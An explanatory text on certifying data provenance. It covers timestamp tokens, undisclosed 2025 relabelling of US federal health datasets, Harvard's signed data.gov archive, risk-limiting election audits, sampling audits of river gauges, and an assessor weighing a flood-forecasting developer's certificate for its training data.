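A token shows that a record existed at a certain time, but not that it is the current record. After a house is sold, the old and new owners' entries both have valid tokens, so a dishonest clerk could show a buyer either one. Deletion is also hard to detect, because removing a record and its token leaves all the other tokens valid. Exposing either trick would require numbering the entries and regularly committing to a complete list of the current ones. KSI also cannot detect a wrong name entered by an official with proper access.

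Outsiders can verify a record if they have the exact data, its token and the published value, but somebody at the register has to give them the first two. A person with only a printed extract cannot hash the original record, and medical data is too private to hand to strangers. An auditor with access could certify that chosen records have not changed since the dates of their tokens, with little need to trust the register's staff. The auditor would need other evidence to certify that the register is complete or correct.

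### Federal health data changed by its owner

A system like Estonia's gives no warning when a dataset's owner publishes a new version and gets a valid token for it. In 2025, US agencies changed many of their public health datasets in this way, mostly without telling users.

Janet Freilich, a law professor, and Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine, reported the changes in *The Lancet* in July 2025. They examined changes made between 20 January and 25 March 2025 to datasets from the Department of Veterans Affairs, the federal health department and its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Trump officials 'secretly' changed US health data in 'gender ideology' crackdown* (Galvin, 2025) reports that they studied 232 datasets and excluded any that the agencies update regularly, presumably because routine changes would have obscured the others.

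According to The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*, the researchers used Microsoft Word's comparison tool to check the current version of each dataset against an older copy in the Internet Archive. The table combines counts from the two reports, and some rows overlap.

| Finding | Datasets |
|---|---|
| In the study | 232 |
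| Substantially altered | About half |
| "Gender" changed to "sex" | 106 |
| Column headings or other categories changed | 89 |
| Descriptive text changed | About 25 |
| Change noted by the agency | 15 |

Four per cent of the changes came in late January and 72 per cent in March. The agencies gave no explanation. Freilich and Kesselheim suspect that the agencies were complying with a presidential order of 20 January 2025 to use "sex" instead of "gender".

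The study compared words, not numbers, so it cannot show whether anyone altered the figures. Many federal datasets had no archived copy, so the sample may not be representative. In a quarter of the altered datasets, the new wording made the descriptions more consistent, so some changes may have been improvements. An agency that relabelled a column for consistency could still have disclosed the change.

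A new label can make correct numbers misleading. People may answer a question about their gender differently from one about their sex, so a column of answers about gender is wrong under the heading "sex". A program that looks for a column called "gender" will stop with an error, and somebody will investigate, but a language model that reads the description may treat the new label as correct.

One of the altered datasets, from the Department of Veterans Affairs, is about veterans' use of health care in 2021. The department published it in 2022 and did not change it until 5 March 2025, when a column called "gender" became "sex". Suppose the department had signed both versions:

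| Version | Column heading | Hash begins | Does the department's signature verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Gender | 7c1e | Yes |
| March 2025 | Sex | d940 | Yes |

A researcher who downloaded the file in April 2025 and checked its signature would have found nothing wrong. The department owns the data and holds the private key, so it can validly sign any version it publishes. Only someone who had kept the 2022 file could have shown that the heading had changed. If the department had signed that file too, it could not have dismissed the old copy as a forgery.

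These agencies are the authoritative source, so the NSA's advice to use authoritative sources does not help here. An assessor can instead ask for every version to remain available, with a note of what changed. PsyPost reports that Freilich and Kesselheim want agencies to adopt full version tracking and that they recommend spot checks against archived copies.

### Harvard's signed copies

On 6 February 2025, the Library Innovation Lab (2025) at Harvard Law School released an independent copy of the datasets linked from data.gov, the US government's data catalogue. It held more than 311,000 datasets, totaling 16 terabytes, that the lab had collected in 2024 and 2025. The lab planned to add new datasets daily, and it published its software so that others could build similar archives.

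In an earlier announcement, the Library Innovation Lab (2025) wrote that its purpose was to download, "sign as authentic" and share public data. Hardy, who leads the lab's work on public data, explains that users can check that a copy has not changed since the lab made it. The signature therefore establishes less than "authentic" might suggest. The accompanying metadata records the data's source and who has held it since. Data Rescue Project's *The Library Innovation Lab Launches Data.gov Archive Search* adds that the archive uses BagIt, a Library of Congress standard for transferring digital files.

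The lab can certify that a file has not changed since the lab collected it, and that the file came from a particular government address. To accept the second claim, the verifier has to trust that the lab copied the file faithfully. The lab cannot certify that the agency processed a survey properly or that the figures are right.

The collection date matters for every dataset an assessor looks up. A copy from 2024 predates the changes that Freilich and Kesselheim found, while one from early February 2025 predates most of them but may contain some of the January changes. The lab's signature would be equally valid on both copies.

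A second archive reduces the need to trust the first. Hardy recalls that forging government records was nearly impossible when agencies distributed them on paper, because there were too many legitimate copies. If the Internet Archive and the Harvard archive independently collected the same file on different days in 2024, a forger would have to alter both copies in the same way. Ten mirrors of Harvard's archive would protect the data from loss but would not provide any more evidence that Harvard had copied it correctly.

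An archive can show that a label changed, but not which label is right. For the veterans' dataset, an assessor would have to find the original form and read its questions. The form is better evidence than either version of the file because it shows what the data was about before anyone labelled it.

### How paper ballots check an election result

Election officials can use a risk-limiting audit to check the result that counting machines reported against a sample of the paper ballots that voters marked. If the reported winner is wrong, the audit must have at least a stated chance, such as 95 per cent, of leading to a full hand count, which then replaces the machine result. The other 5 per cent is the risk limit, the greatest chance that the audit leaves a wrong winner in place.

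In 2017, Colorado became the first US state to run such audits statewide. They work as follows:

1. Officials publish the results, with a list of where all the paper ballots are stored.
2. They roll dice in public to produce a random number, which determines the ballots in the sample. Nobody can know in advance which ballots need to look right.
3. They find the chosen ballots and read them by eye.
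4. If the ballots support the result strongly enough, the audit ends. Otherwise officials draw more, and if necessary they count every ballot by hand.

If the machines keep a record of how they read each ballot, the auditors can compare the paper with that record. Suppose the reported winner led by 10 per cent of the ballots. A misread ballot can add at most two votes to that lead, by taking one from the true winner and giving it to the other candidate, so at least 5 per cent of the ballots must be misread for the reported winner to be wrong. If that many were misread, the chance that 59 random ballots would all match their records is at most 0.95^59, or just under 5 per cent. Real audits check a few more ballots to allow for harmless errors.

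Without a record for each ballot, the auditors can only tally the sampled votes. One method keeps a running score that starts at 1. If the reported result was 55 to 45 per cent, each sampled vote for the winner multiplies the score by 1.1 and each vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. The audit confirms the result when the score reaches 20. If the election was really a tie, the two factors average exactly 1, so the score does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This method needs a much larger sample than an audit with a record for each ballot, as the table shows for a risk limit of 5 per cent.

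| Winner's lead, as a share of ballots | Share misread if the winner is wrong | Ballots to compare, if all match | Average number to tally instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | At least 10% | 29 | About 150 |
| 10% | At least 5% | 59 | About 610 |
| 2% | At least 1% | 299 | About 15,000 |
| 0.2% | At least 0.1% | 2,995 | About 1.5 million |

The sample size depends on the lead and hardly at all on the number of voters, so 59 ballots are enough for a city or a country. The sample can be this small because the audit checks only who won, so the exact totals may still be slightly wrong.

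An election authority can therefore certify the winner without trusting the counting software, but everybody still has to trust that the stored ballots are the ones the voters marked. If someone replaced a box of ballots before the audit, the sample would confirm the wrong result, so officials need seals, witnesses and a count of the ballots issued.

### An equivalent for river gauges

A painted scale on the riverbank can serve the same purpose as the paper ballots, as long as surveyors have fixed its height and the gauge's software has no connection to it. An inspector reads the scale and compares it with the level the gauge signed at that moment.

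If the river agency knew which gauges the inspectors would visit, technicians could clean them the day before. Choosing the gauges only by rolling dice in public would reveal them to the agency. The assessor can prevent this by picking a secret number and publishing its hash before anyone rolls the dice. A program then combines the number with the dice result to choose the gauges. The agency can't predict the choice because it doesn't know the number, and the published hash keeps the assessor from changing the number after the roll to steer the choice. After the visits, the assessor reveals the number so that anyone can confirm the list.

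The sample should consist of gauges, not individual readings, because a silted gauge gives thousands of wrong readings in a row. If 20 of the 400 gauges are faulty, a random sample of 55 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. One discrepancy of more than 2 cm should lead to more visits, and further errors found on those visits should lead to an inspection of all 400 gauges.

Visits in dry weather miss faults that appear only in high water and attackers who alter only flood readings. Hydrologists use a cheap instrument called a crest-stage gauge to record high water between visits. It is an upright tube containing a stick and powdered cork. The cork floats up as the river rises and clings to the stick at the highest level when the water falls, so an inspector can read that level days later.

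The assessor should pick floods from the tube records and look for each one in the archive, because a sample drawn from the archive would miss any flood that had been erased. If 299 randomly chosen tube records all agree with the archive, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the floods recorded by tubes are missing from the archive or wrong in it. This check can't cover most of the 20-year archive unless the agency installed tubes years ago, though old paper charts and flood marks on buildings can be used to check a few of the largest floods.

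The gap between a river's level and the danger mark also plays the same role as the size of an election lead. A reading 2 m below the mark can be wrong by 30 cm without changing any warning, but an error of 5 cm may matter just below the mark. Inspectors should therefore spend most of their effort on towns where rivers often come close to flooding.

### Judging a certificate for the flood data

Suppose the flood developer now submits the certificate below, and the assessor has to decide whether the emergency service can rely on it.

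| Claim | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the archive since noon UTC on 2 March 2026 | A root in a public log, co-signed by the river agency, a university and the assessor's office | Accept |
| Every reading came from one of the 400 listed gauges | The agency's signature on each month's readings since January 2019, and a single signature from 2025 on everything earlier | Accept with conditions |
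| The developer only converted units and filled gaps of up to an hour | The raw readings, the program, a signed log and an outside team's repetition | Accept |
| The deployed model learned from this archive's training set and no other data | A signed report from a protected server in the developer's building | Refuse |
| At least 999 in 1,000 readings lie within 2 cm of the true level | 800 routine inspections, none of which found a larger error | Refuse |

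The assessor can accept the first claim if the root they compute from the archive matches the one in the log. The developer could not have replaced the archive since March without help from the co-signers, one of which is the assessor's own office.

The second claim is well supported for about 98 million readings, because the agency signed them within a month of recording them. The agency signed the other 182 million, from 2006 to 2018, in 2025. As with the veterans' file, that signature validates whatever the agency held when it signed, including any changes it had made by then. The assessor should require the developer to reword the claim for those years to say only that the agency supplied the readings in 2025. The assessor should also require the developer to compare the readings from 2006 to 2011 with the copy that a university downloaded in 2012, and the agency to explain every difference,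 which may be a proper correction, such as a new survey of a gauge's height. For 2012 to 2018, the claim about the readings' source depends on the agency's word.

Accepting the third claim requires little trust in the developer. The outside team wrote its own conversion program, ran it on the raw readings and got a file with the same root. If the developer's conversion had included a hidden step that lowered flood peaks, the roots would have differed.

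The fourth claim fails because the evidence does not establish that the developer used "no other data". The developer owns the building and could have physically tampered with the server, and nobody outside the company has reviewed the training program, which could have loaded a second file. The developer could move the server and pay for a review, but retraining the model is simpler. Training on 224 million short readings takes little compute, so the assessor can have the program reviewed, run it on a separate machine with the certified training set and freshly generated random weights, and give the resulting model to the emergency service. It then no longer matters which data the developer used for the original model. Somebody must test the new model's forecasts, because its weights will differ from the original's.

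For the fifth claim, 800 inspections are too few. With no errors in 800 random checks, the true error rate could still be 0.37 per cent, nearly four times what the developer claims. Supporting the claim would take about 3,000 random checks with no errors. Technicians also made the inspections on planned visits, mostly in good weather, so the sample was not random. Three gauges that silted up for three years each would produce 315,360 wrong readings, more than the 280,320 that the limit of 1 in 1,000 allows in the whole archive.

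The developer should replace this claim with one that it can support and that matters more for warnings. For example, it could claim that at least 99% of the flood peaks recorded by crest-stage gauges appear in the archive to within 10 cm, and check 299 of those peaks. It could also publish the 800 inspection results as they are, with their dates, and let readers judge them.

The emergency service should not base evacuations on the model's forecasts alone until the retrained model has passed its tests and the check of flood peaks is complete. Meanwhile, it can run the model alongside the simple water-level alarms and see how often the two disagree. The live readings need a separate certificate. The assessor should write down what would end the two acceptances. For example, if the agency publishes a revised archive, the old certificate still covers the old file, but the developer has to apply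 again before training on the new one.
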